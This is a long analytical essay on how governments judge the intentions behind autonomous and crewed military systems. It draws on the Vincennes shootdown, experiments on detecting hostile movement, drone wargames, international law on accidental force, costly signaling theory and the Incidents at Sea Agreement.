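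The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the console of the man who made them showed the aircraft climbing. Medical experts who examined the case suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which, once a person is sure of the story, "the mind may reject incongruent data". The ship's air warfare officer passed the reports to the captain without checking his own console, and later explained that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Three others also thought that the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached this view independently, and if they were only repeating the first man's mistake, their agreement added no evidence of a descent.

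Much of the other evidence was weak too. The aircraft was flying toward the *Vincennes*, but the ship was about a mile from the center of a civilian air route, so an airliner would also have flown toward it. Airlines had scheduled ten flights from Bandar Abbas that day, whereas Iranian F-14s had made several flights from there over the previous few days. The airliner's failure to answer repeated warnings was more suspicious, although a crew not listening to the distress channel would also have stayed silent.

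Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought these errors were not decisive. He pointed out that an attacker could send a civilian code or fly along a civilian route as a disguise. But airliners nearly always do both and attackers only sometimes do, so both should still have counted in the aircraft's favor. Crowe wrote that the captain had every right to suspect the aircraft until somebody proved otherwise, and that "The proof never came." An observer will never find such proof if they dismiss every innocent sign as a disguise and accept every suspicious sign as genuine.

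General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, agreed that the captain had acted correctly on the information he had, but thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* notes that another American warship, the USS *Sides*, was tracking the same aircraft and judged it non-hostile seconds before the launch. The *Sides* was not in the gunfight, which may have made it easier for its crew to believe what their instruments showed.

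The mistake also reached Washington. In the first official account, Crowe described the airliner as diving, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. A government choosing its response that afternoon would have relied on the crew's story instead of the ship's data.

### How well people read movement

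Laboratory studies can test whether people read movements well when they are not under fire. In *Detection of Hostile Intent by Spatial Movements*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had participants steer a ship on a screen, one step at a time, among six computer-controlled ships. One of the six was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship by closing in or shadowed it by copying its movements. Participants had up to 35 moves to work out which ship was hostile and what it was doing. They identified the hostile ship only about 60% of the time even when no ship moved randomly, and random movement lowered their accuracy.

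A follow-up, *How history trails and set size influence detection of hostile intentions*, used data from 33 people recruited online and made a quarter of every ship's moves random. The other five ships sailed toward fixed points or patrolled in rectangles. Participants named both the right ship and the right behavior in 62% of trials, compared with the 8.3% expected from guessing. Trails showing each ship's last nine positions raised accuracy from 57% to 66%, which suggests that part of the difficulty was remembering where the ships had been. In a second experiment with 33 people, accuracy fell from 58% with three ships to 47% with six, and a real radar screen may show hundreds.

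Hunting is the behavior a crew most needs to notice early, but it is also the hardest to notice at that stage. It was much harder to detect from far away, while distance made little difference to detecting shadowing. A distant hunter needs only small changes of heading to keep closing in, so it looks like a ship on its way somewhere else.

These results apply to machines more directly than the *Vincennes* case does, because simple programs controlled the ships. But the participants had no naval training, and every trial included a hostile ship. The experiments therefore measured how well people find an attacker they know is present, not how often they would accuse an innocent ship when there is no attacker.

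Automated help has limits too. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) added a program that highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. Participants became faster and more accurate but still fell well short of the best possible performance, and explaining why the program had chosen that ship helped little. On the *Vincennes*, the radar system already had the right altitude, so a better algorithm would have helped only if the crew had believed its output.

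### Governments that see a plan

Officials who receive an operator's report add their own expectations. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that governments see their rivals as more centralized and coordinated than those rivals are. Officials know how much confusion there is in their own ministries, but they see only the results of a rival's decisions. If a border patrol strays on the day the rival's president gives an angry speech, the two look like parts of one plan, although the patrol may have been lost.

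*Knowing the Adversary* (2014), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines which evidence governments use to judge a rival's intentions. She studied British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American assessments of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. Leaders relied heavily on their own beliefs and on vivid personal impressions, such as those from meetings with the other side's leaders. Intelligence agencies gave more weight to military capabilities, which they had the staff and expertise to track. A president and an intelligence chief could therefore agree on the facts but disagree about a rival's intentions, because they paid attention to different evidence.

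Leaders' impressions of each other and counts of military equipment both become less useful when a rival's machines select some of their own actions. A leader may correctly conclude from a summit that a rival wants peace, but will not learn there how the rival's patrol drones will carry out their orders. An intelligence agency can count those drones without knowing what software they run.

Coordination also becomes weaker evidence of a plan. If forty crewed boats turn toward a port at the same moment, somebody has almost certainly given an order. Forty autonomous boats running the same software might do it because of one faulty update. An official with the tendency Jervis described would see a plan in either case.

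A machine's reaction to the observer remains informative whatever software it runs, and so do the sender's choices, such as whether it armed the machine or tried to recall it. The RAND report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) points out that deterrence used to depend mainly on people understanding other people. With autonomous forces, people also have to understand machines, and machines have to interpret both people and other machines.

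### Losing a drone and losing a pilot

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, uses the contrast to ask whether losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. The two cases can't settle this, because the jet was also the second aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months.

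Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which national security professionals planned the American response to the loss of a military aircraft. Each group was randomly assigned a scenario in which the aircraft was either crewed or a drone, with all other details the same. Groups that had lost a drone tended to choose more restrained responses, and a survey experiment with military officers supported this result.

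He had proposed two reasons to expect restraint. Officials who have lost only a machine see less need to weaken the attacker or protect their country's reputation, and they are less angry. President Trump gave a similar explanation in 2019 after Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million, saying, "We had nobody in the drone."

In another part of the games, participants could choose between a B-2 bomber and an uncrewed version. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reports that some preferred the crewed one because it showed "skin in the game", and that many teams asked to send both. The article also raises the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react to a loss as the American participants did.

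Restraint after each loss may not reduce the number of wars. Lin-Greenberg, in *Game of Drones*, expects drones to make disputes more frequent but less intense. Suppose crewed aircraft are involved in 10 incidents a year along a border, each with a 10% chance of leading to wider fighting, or one escalation a year on average. If drones raise the number of incidents to 40 and cut the chance to 2%, the average falls to 0.8. At 60 incidents a year it rises to 1.2, even though each incident is still much less likely to escalate than before.

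### When machines answer machines

The drones in those games were remotely operated, and people decided how to respond to their loss. RAND's 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* used a wargame to explore a conflict in which both sides had autonomous forces. It concludes that machine decisions could cause escalation that nobody wanted, partly because machines decide quickly and partly because they don't interpret events as people do. But RAND didn't run matching games with slower or crewed forces for comparison. The game can show one way a crisis could escalate, but not how likely that is or how much speed adds to the risk.

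An article from NDU Press (2023) distinguishes two kinds of unwanted escalation. In accidental escalation, the event was unintended, as when a faulty drone opens fire. In inadvertent escalation, a government acts deliberately but fails to foresee how seriously its rival will take the action. Autonomous systems can produce both in quick succession. For example, one side's drone may fire by mistake, and the other side's may then return fire as designed.

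Lin-Greenberg's result and RAND's are compatible because they concern different moments. In Lin-Greenberg's games, people showed restraint after they had learned of a loss and discussed what to do. If armed machines are allowed to return fire on their own, the fighting can escalate before any such discussion starts. Suppose two autonomous patrol boats each return fire within five seconds, and their commanders need ten minutes to learn of the exchange and order them to stop. If their ammunition lasted, the boats could fire 120 times between them before the order arrived.

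If the boats sink only each other, both governments may still choose restraint, but the reason for restraint disappears if a shot hits a crewed ship. Drone losses should therefore provoke least when people control the response and nobody is nearby. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarizes the argument that machine speed will cause "flash wars". That argument is most worrying where crewed and autonomous forces operate close together under orders to fire back automatically. No experiment has yet compared these conditions directly by varying both the presence of a crew and the speed of the response.

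### Can a state use force by accident?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". Lawyers disagree about whether a state can break this rule unintentionally, as Russia may have done in Galați. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that it can. Tsvetelina van Benthem and Michael Schmitt, in Just Security in June 2026, find the law unclear but lean toward requiring intent. Both sides accept that the general law of state responsibility doesn't settle the question, so the answer depends on Article 2(4) itself.

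"Intent" can mean several things, which is part of the difficulty. Buchan describes three versions and rejects them all in favor of a test based on what a reasonable state would have expected. The table shows whether, under each test, a state would break the rule by deploying a weapon or drone that causes serious harm.

| What happens | Intent to hit that target | Intent to use force against that state | Intent to use force against anyone | Buchan's test |
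|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on state B hits the wrong building in B | No | Yes | Yes | If the error was foreseeable |
| An attack on state B hits state C | No | No | Yes | If the error was foreseeable |
| A surveillance drone crashes into a house in state B | No | No | No | If the crash was foreseeable |

The dispute starts with the article's wording. Van Benthem and Schmitt think that force "against" a state suggests force directed at it, and that the reference to "international relations" suggests deliberate dealings between governments. They admit this isn't conclusive. In ordinary English a runaway car can crash against a wall, so the word "against" is weak evidence of intent.

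Another argument for requiring intent is that the same article bans threats of force, which do require it. That requirement need not extend to the use of force, because a state can easily damage another country by accident but cannot threaten one by accident. Van Benthem and Schmitt accept that threats and uses of force may differ.

They also argue from the Charter's purpose, noting that its drafters had just lived through a war that governments had started deliberately. Buchan replies that the drafting records describe an "absolute all-inclusive prohibition". He adds that requiring intent would leave victims unprotected whenever they could not prove what a foreign government had wanted. Autonomous systems strengthen this point, because their behavior can be poor evidence of what their sender wanted.

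States' statements have been mixed. In 1999 an American aircraft using outdated maps bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China called this a breach of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq said that it violated the Charter. None specifically cited the ban on force. Buchan thinks they meant it anyway, while other scholars take China's omission as a sign that the rule requires hostile intent. More recently, Australia and New Zealand have said that the "intended or reasonably expected" effects of a cyber operation help determine whether it is a use of force. In contrast, van Benthem and Schmitt note that no state had accused Russia of using force against Romania over Galați. They concede that governments may keep quiet to avoid escalation, so silence is weak evidence of a legal opinion.

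### What a sender should have expected

Buchan holds a state responsible only for harm it caused, meaning harm that would not have happened without the state's action and that a reasonable state in its position would have expected. Suppose a government's surveillance drone crashes into a foreign village in a storm. Under this test, the government has used force if it launched the drone despite a storm forecast, but not if the forecast was good and the storm was a freak event.

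The same reasoning applies to jamming. A state whose drone has already crashed after jamming should expect this to happen again, but it would not be responsible for a crash caused by a new method it could not have foreseen. The state that did the jamming may also be responsible if it should have expected the drone to come down and hurt somebody.

A state that hasn't tested a system properly can expect almost any behavior from it, so Buchan would hold the state responsible for nearly all the resulting harm. In a June letter to the defense secretary, U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) warned about the risks of rapidly revising the directive on autonomous weapons, including by shortening tests. On Buchan's view, a government that shortened its tests would find it harder to call a later accident unforeseeable.

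Van Benthem and Schmitt object that foreseeability may cover too much. Russia knows that Ukrainian defenses sometimes push its drones toward other countries. They ask whether every Russian launch is then a use of force against those neighbors, and whether Ukraine uses force against the Baltic states when Russian jamming sends Ukrainian drones there.

Buchan's theory partly answers the objection because it requires serious harm to have occurred. A drone that crosses the border and lands in a field would not count, nor would its launch. Van Benthem and Schmitt don't accept this requirement, which makes their objection look stronger than it would under Buchan's assumptions. But even Buchan would have to hold Ukraine responsible if one of its diverted drones did serious and foreseeable damage in Latvia. That is an uncomfortable result for a state defending itself, though this responsibility alone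 would not entitle Latvia to attack Ukraine.

### What the victim may do

Article 51 of the Charter allows a state to defend itself by force against an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice generally treats an armed attack as graver than a mere use of force. A stray drone could therefore put its sender in breach of the law without giving the victim a right to strike back.

The Court considered intent in *Oil Platforms* (2003). The United States had claimed self-defense for attacking Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. In the judgment, as quoted by Just Security, the Court found that the missile, allegedly fired from more than 100 kilometres away, could not have been aimed at that particular tanker and had been "simply programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters". The Court also saw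 no proof that Iran had laid a mine that struck another ship, the *Bridgeton*, with the specific intention of harming it or other American vessels.

Van Benthem and Schmitt read this as making an armed attack depend on intent, and note that critics prefer an objective test. Applied literally to autonomous weapons, the Court's reasoning would leave a large gap. A state that releases a drone to find and destroy any warship in a strait has not aimed it at a specific ship either. The victim would struggle to prove a specific intention, even though the state plainly intended to sink a warship. A better test would be whether the victim belonged to the group of targets that the state had set the weapon to attack.

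A victim can still demand compensation for an unlawful act that falls short of an armed attack. It can also take countermeasures, which are normally illegal steps, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that the law permits to press a wrongdoer to stop. Countermeasures can't include bombing the launch site. Even if Article 2(4) requires intent, an accidental incursion can violate other rules, including the duty to respect the victim's sovereignty.

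Stopping the drone is separate from punishing its sender. Van Benthem and Schmitt leave open whether a state may use self-defense against force that nobody intended, but it would be strange if a state had to let a malfunctioning drone hit a hospital because its owner meant no harm. Shooting down an uncrewed drone over its own territory also does little damage if the state has misread the intent. A strike on the sender's territory could start a war over a navigation error, so a state should demand much better evidence before ordering one.

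### When the defender is wrong

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake of fact, such as taking an airliner for a fighter, excuses a state that fires in supposed self-defense. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, Iran told the International Court of Justice that the United States had fired on the airliner intentionally. It added that even a mistaken identification would have been grossly negligent and would not have made the shootdown "any less unlawful". The two countries settled in 1996, so the Court never ruled.

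The American investigation and Iran's argument were about different questions. Under the rules of engagement, an officer is judged by the facts known at the time, and people the captain trusted had told him that a fighter was diving at his ship. His decision could therefore be reasonable while his country was still responsible for the deaths. But the correct altitude was on a screen in the same room, which makes it harder to say what was "known at the time."

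Automatic defenses make the excuse harder to apply. Buchan gives the example of a warship whose AI system misidentifies an aircraft and shoots it down. If no person considered the aircraft before the system fired, nobody held a false belief about it that a court could judge honest or reasonable. The court would instead have to ask what the commander believed when switching the system on, including how often the commander expected it to mistake an airliner for a fighter.

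## Signals that a hostile sender would not send

A government that wants its neighbors to leave its drones alone can announce that they are harmless. The announcement is easy to make, and a government planning a surprise attack has at least as much reason to make it. If peaceful and hostile governments would make it equally often, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer should ignore it. Political scientists call such statements cheap talk.

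A signal is more convincing if a hostile sender would find it too expensive to imitate. If the observer's trust is worth B to the sender, the signal works when

cost to a harmless sender < B < cost to a hostile sender

Suppose a government gains 10 if an observer believes it is harmless, and it can signal this by removing the weapons from a fleet of patrol drones. A harmless government loses 4 by removing them, mostly because of the work involved, and ends up 6 better off. A hostile government would lose 15, because it would also give up the attack it was planning, and would end up 5 worse off. Only the harmless government sends the signal, so the observer can believe it.

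If the hostile government finds a way to put the weapons back within a day, its cost of signaling falls to 8. It then gains 2 by sending the signal, so both governments send it and the observer learns nothing from it. The harmless government still has to bear its cost of 4, because it would look hostile if it didn't send the signal.

The economist Michael Spence worked out this logic for job applicants in 1973. As *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains, an employer who pays more for education can get applicants to sort themselves by ability, provided that education is sufficiently more burdensome for the less able ones.

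Observers rarely know how much a rival would lose by sending a signal, so most signals make hostility less likely without ruling it out. Suppose all harmless governments would send a particular signal, but only half of hostile ones would, because the other half would lose too much by sending it. An observer who began with a 20% probability of hostility should lower it to about 11% after seeing the signal.

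An observer can also restore a signal that hostile senders have become willing to send. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, suggests limited opposition that continues whatever the sender does. If the observer always keeps some air defenses on alert, its trust is worth less to the sender, perhaps 6 instead of 10. A hostile government, which would give up 8 to send the signal, then no longer gains by sending it, but a harmless one, which would give up only 4, still does. The drawback is that the observer must stay partly on guard even against a harmless neighbor.

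### Four ways to pay

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two kinds of costly signal. Leaders who tie their hands suffer a cost only if they later break a commitment, usually because voters at home would punish them. Leaders who sink costs incur them at the start, for instance by mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

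Quek (2020) pointed out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that these kinds differ in when the sender pays and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. The two remaining combinations are installment costs and reducible costs. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four to AI. The table gives an example of each for patrol drones.

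| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | Publishing operating limits, such as a minimum distance from a neighbor's coast |
| Sunk costs | At the start | None | Rebuilding the drones without a weapon bay |
| Installment costs | Later, often in stages | None | Accepting monthly inspections for years |
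| Reducible costs | At the start | The sender recovers some or all of the cost | Leaving a deposit with a third country |

Real signals usually combine these mechanisms. Removing a weapon bay, for example, has a sunk cost that is the same for every government. The removal helps observers tell whether a government is hostile because only a hostile one would mind losing the chance to attack.

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over territory. The signal behind the threat cost 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. A cost of 10 made the threat more believable under every mechanism, but a cost of 2 helped only if the country could recover it by carrying out the threat. The experiment measured belief in threats between unnamed countries, so it is only indirect evidence about how officials would take a promise of restraint. In an earlier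 game experiment by Quek, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents gave way equally often with or without the signal.

### Why a flat fee can fail

The separating condition assumed that both kinds of sender value trust equally, but a hostile one may value it more because trust gives it the chance to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem for a United States that might gain overwhelming power from AI and wants to reassure its rivals. The same reasoning applies to a fleet of drones.

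Suppose a distrustful neighbor would do 10 units of damage to a government, whether harmless or hostile, and a hostile government could gain another 20 by attacking a neighbor that trusted it. Trust is then worth 10 units to the harmless government and 30 to the hostile one. If sending a signal of good intentions meant losing 12 units, only the hostile government would send it. No signal that imposes the same loss on both governments can deter only the hostile one, whether the loss comes all at once or in stages.

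If the sender instead pays a deposit of 25 that it forfeits by attacking, the hostile government would lose 5 overall from an attack and is better off keeping the peace. Both kinds of government pay the deposit, so the observer still can't tell them apart, but neither has a reason to attack. In Patell and Guest's model, a deposit reveals the hostile government only if that government would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused.

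The deposit has to be larger than the gain from an attack, which may be more than any government would agree to put up. A hostile government could also wait to attack until it got the money back. Patell and Guest suggest depositing an asset that the sender can leave abroad indefinitely and still use, such as AI chips that are located in a country able to seize them and that the sender operates remotely.

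### Promises that a machine can break

Yoder notes that, in its pure form, tying hands loses an honest sender nothing, because an honest sender never breaks the promise. But an autonomous system can break it by accident. Suppose a government publishes a limit of 20 kilometres from its neighbor's coast for its drones. A violation would lose it 40 in trade and goodwill, and trust is again worth 10 to either kind of sender. If the drones have a 10% chance of straying over the limit, an honest government loses 4 on average by making the promise. If heavy jamming raises the chance to 30%, the average loss is 12, which is more than the trust is worth, so the honest government will not make the promise.

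The observer could excuse violations that look like malfunctions, but a hostile government would use the same excuse. If its excuse is believed four times out of five, its expected penalty falls from 40 to 8. That is less than the 10 that trust is worth, so a hostile government would make the promise too, and the promise would no longer distinguish it from an honest one. Accepting half of all excuses would work better here. Under heavy jamming, the expected penalty would then be 6 for the honest government and 20 for the hostile one, so only the honest government would gain by making the promise.

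It is also uncertain who would impose the penalty for breaking a promise. Yoder argues that voters often punish leaders for backing down from a rival but seldom for breaking a promise to one. He cites experiments in which the political penalty for breaking an assurance was weak or absent. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment that found such penalties could make assurances credible. Allies may punish a broken promise, but only if they disapprove of it and could manage without the alliance.

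### Sending a machine instead of a crew

A show of resolve is less convincing without a crew because the sender risks less. Suppose a patrol through a disputed strait is worth 12 to a government that would fight for the strait and 5 to one that wouldn't. If the risk to a pilot subtracts 8 from that value for either government, only the first will send a crewed aircraft, so observers can infer that it would fight. If the risk of losing a drone subtracts only 2, both will send one, so observers can't tell them apart. Some players in the wargames described earlier preferred a crewed bomber for this reason. A sender can partly make up for the missing crew by risking something else of value, such as a very expensive drone.

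Autonomy can also make a threat stronger. Yoder notes that a sender can tie its hands by giving up control over its response. If a government's patrol boats return fire automatically and nobody can call them off, a rival can't hope that officials will lose their nerve. The threat works only if the rival knows about this arrangement and believes it. A government that keeps it secret risks an unintended engagement without deterring anybody.

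A government will find it hard to convince observers that it cannot override its autonomous boats, because a bluffing government could announce the same thing and keep a hidden override. An exercise can show that the boats are able to fire by themselves, but not that no override exists.

A government can delegate restraint in a similar way. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that could fire only after an enemy had attacked, and weapons with a geofence, a software boundary beyond which they won't work. A geofence only has to establish where the weapon is, which is much simpler than judging who started a fight. But if it relies on satellite navigation, the weapon's owner could defeat it by spoofing the position. The restraint would also have to cover most of the arsenal, or the owner could attack with the rest.

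The larger difficulty is that a sender can undo a software restraint without anyone outside noticing. Patell and Guest point out that anyone who holds an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can cheaply reverse the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A sender therefore has to show that the restraint existed when inspectors looked and that nobody has changed it since. Attestation might help. Without it, a hostile government gives up almost nothing by accepting a strict geofence, because it can delete the geofence an hour before an attack.

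### Can one state know another's intentions?

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) that great powers can hardly ever get enough information, from signals or any other source, to be confident that another means them no harm. He examines pairs of states that supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the two superpowers as the Cold War was ending. He finds that even these states remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security.

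Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd are more hopeful. In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), they were among the scholars who replied to an earlier article by Rosato. They argue that states can reveal their intentions through restraint. A state that wants only security can cut its forces, pass up easy conquests, accept arms control or choose defensive weapons over offensive ones. A state that wants to expand would lose much more by doing these things. Yoder quotes Kydd as writing in 2005 that signals able to distinguish the two kinds of state "will always be available", and that if reassurance fails, at least one side is probably hostile.

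Kydd's inference is too strong. A harmless state that faces a dangerous third state may need its offensive weapons. If it would lose 12 by giving them up and gain only 10 from being trusted, it will stay armed and look hostile. Kydd and Glaser both acknowledge such losses. Yoder adds that an observer may misjudge what a dispute is about. In the late nineteenth century the United States quarreled with Britain over issues in the Western Hemisphere, but once these were settled in America's favor, the two countries' remaining goals were largely compatible.

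Rosato sets a demanding standard. An observer who can't be confident of a neighbor's intentions may still learn enough to lower its estimate of the probability of an attack from 20% to 11%, which could change how many aircraft it keeps on alert. Yoder concludes that reassuring a rival is possible but harder than convincing it that one is willing to fight, especially for a rising power, which has reason to behave well until it is strong.

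Software updates make changing intentions a more pressing worry, because they can make a drone fleet more dangerous overnight. Suppose a neighbor removes the weapon bays from forty patrol drones, installs a geofence 20 kilometres from the observer's coast, and accepts monthly inspections of both. Putting the bays back would take six months, so inspectors who can see all the drones would discover the work at least five months before it was finished. An observer that needs two months to reinforce its coast would have time to respond, so it doesn't have to know what the neighbor will want next year. But the geofence can be removed with one update, even the day after an inspection. Kydd and Glaser's argument therefore holds up well for the weapon bays, while Rosato's pessimism is justified for the geofence.

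A sincere government may also change its mind or lose power. In Patell and Guest's model, an observer holds back only if

chance that a restrained sender turns aggressive ≤ cost of acting now / loss from a later attack

Suppose acting now would do the observer 5 units of harm and an attack would do it 100. The observer can then tolerate a 5% chance of attack. Suppose also that there is a 12% chance that the neighbor's next government will be hostile. If the neighbor has only geofenced its armed drones, the risk is too high, even if the observer is certain that the present government is sincere. If the neighbor has removed the drones' weapon bays, the observer can wait, because it would have months to respond if the new government began to rearm.

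Rosato, Kydd and Glaser disagree about what governments want, but a faulty update could send the drones over the coast even if the government still wanted peace. Removing the weapon bays would limit the damage in that case too. A deposit would not, although the risk of losing it would give the government a reason to test its updates more carefully. A sender can also pay for testing publicly, and CSET lists investment in test facilities as an example of a sunk cost. Such spending is better evidence that a government is trying to prevent accidents than that it is peaceful, since a government planning an attack also needs drones that work.

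## Agreements that make encounters easier to read

A government can show restraint on its own, for instance by removing the weapon bays from its drones, but two rivals can also agree in advance how their machines will behave when they meet. Such an agreement is a confidence-building measure, a practice such as notification or a rule of conduct that rivals agree on to avoid misreading each other. Once harmless machines follow a known rule, an observer can learn something about a rival's intentions when one of its machines breaks the rule.

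### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped each other, and their aircraft practiced attacks on the other side's ships. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that a Soviet bomber making close passes at the carrier USS *Essex* in May 1968 crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on the plane. The United States had proposed talks two months before the crash. The Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972.

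According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement forbids ships from simulating attacks on the other side's ships, launching objects toward them or shining lights on their bridges. Aircraft may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. A ship watching another must keep a safe distance. The agreement doesn't limit how many ships either side has or what weapons they carry.

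The ban on simulated attacks helps an observer judge intent the most, because a mock attack looks like a real one until the aircraft releases a weapon. Suppose that crews see 999 mock attack runs for every real one. If a ban stops 95% of the mock runs, about 50 remain for every real one, and the probability that a given run is real rises from 0.1% to about 2%. Crews would see far fewer runs, but each remaining one would be more dangerous. An officer who fires whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1% would start firing on these runs only after the ban.

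The two sides therefore also needed ways to explain what they were doing. Ships that maneuver near each other must use international signals, and in the first year the navies added a signaling system of their own, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. When a captain signals a turn before making it, the other captain can check the movement against the message. Each side also usually gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés in the two capitals pass on information about incidents, and the navies meet every year to review them.

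The negotiators chose general rules of conduct over fixed distances. For example, ships must "remain well clear" of each other. An experienced captain can judge what that means in given sea conditions, but a programmer has to give a drone a specific distance. If one side chooses 500 metres and the other 2 kilometres, the second side's drone may classify a pass that the first side considers ordinary as a threat.

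### Evidence that it worked

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Yom Kippur War without a serious incident between them. But relations between the two governments were also improving in the early 1970s, so the agreement may not be the only reason.

The years after relations soured are more informative. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), the United States complained in April 1980 of six violations in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan four months earlier. Two more incidents followed the complaint. The navy considered postponing that year's review, but a Pentagon lawyer objected that the review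 was the place to seek redress for violations. The American delegation went to Moscow in May as planned.

Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped." The Americans also changed how their fighters joined up with Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Lehman had a reason to praise an arrangement his own service ran. Even so, both sides made specific changes while political relations were getting worse, so an improvement in relations can't explain them.

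The U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea (INCSEA) agreement did not stop deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ships in Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea, where the United States claimed a right of passage. Still, the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists 11 other NATO members that signed similar agreements. The American and Russian navies still held their annual review in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

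### The fighter and the drone

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on a remotely piloted American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. The drone then crashed. Shugart (2024) argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* that these actions would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew. The agreement defines aircraft as manned military craft, so its rules on approaching them don't cover drones.

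The United States says the fighter struck the drone. According to PBS's *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military dialogue after Ukraine talks*, Russia denies this and says the drone crashed during a sharp maneuver and had violated a no-fly zone Russia had set up near Crimea.

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a longer report on the same proposals, concedes that a rule would probably not have prevented the incident, since a state can break it. But it would have made the incident easier to judge, because dumping fuel on the drone would have been a violation whether or not the pilot meant to hit it.

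The agreements between the United States and China have similar gaps. A 2014 memorandum sets rules for encounters between the two militaries' ships and aircraft, but Shugart finds that its definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but it doesn't mention blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link. It also relies on radio frequencies that an uncrewed boat may not be able to use.

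An older US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, published in the United Nations Treaty Series (1990), goes further. It forbids interfering with command and control networks if this could harm personnel or damage the other side's equipment. Because damage to equipment is enough, the rule could arguably protect a drone with nobody on board.

### Rules written for autonomous craft

In a 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement". It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave around other countries' forces, and include ways to share information about deployments in disputed areas and to consult after an incident. They point out that outsiders can see how a machine behaves but not its code.

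Maritime prize law is another precedent besides the 1972 agreement. For centuries it governed whom warships and privateers could attack and how ships had to identify themselves. Captains were out of contact with their governments for long periods, as an autonomous vessel may be. The rules collapsed after submarines in the First World War could not follow them without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and navies eventually stopped following them. A rule for drones is similarly unlikely to last if obeying it gets the drone destroyed.

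CNAS's 2024 report proposes adapting the idea to the Indo-Pacific in three stages. The United States and its allies would first declare that they will apply existing encounter rules to their own uncrewed craft. Washington and Beijing would then slightly amend their current agreements. Finally, they would negotiate fuller rules, including radio frequencies for talking to uncrewed craft and bans on blinding their navigation sensors and on using them to carry nuclear weapons. Either side could suspend the rules at any time, except for the nuclear ban.

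The proposals contain several kinds of rule, which differ in how much an observer could learn from them.

Markings such as paint, lights or a radio broadcast could show how autonomous a machine is. An observer who knows that a boat has a remote pilot can treat a sudden turn as somebody's decision, and can be more suspicious if the boat doesn't answer a warning. But according to CNAS, outsiders can't readily verify whether a machine is remotely controlled or autonomous. Whoever sends a piloted boat could mark it as autonomous and blame the software when it rams someone. The mark would also be wrong whenever a boat switched modes, for instance after losing the link to its pilot. Governments could remove one motive for lying by agreeing that the sender is equally responsible for both kinds of boat.

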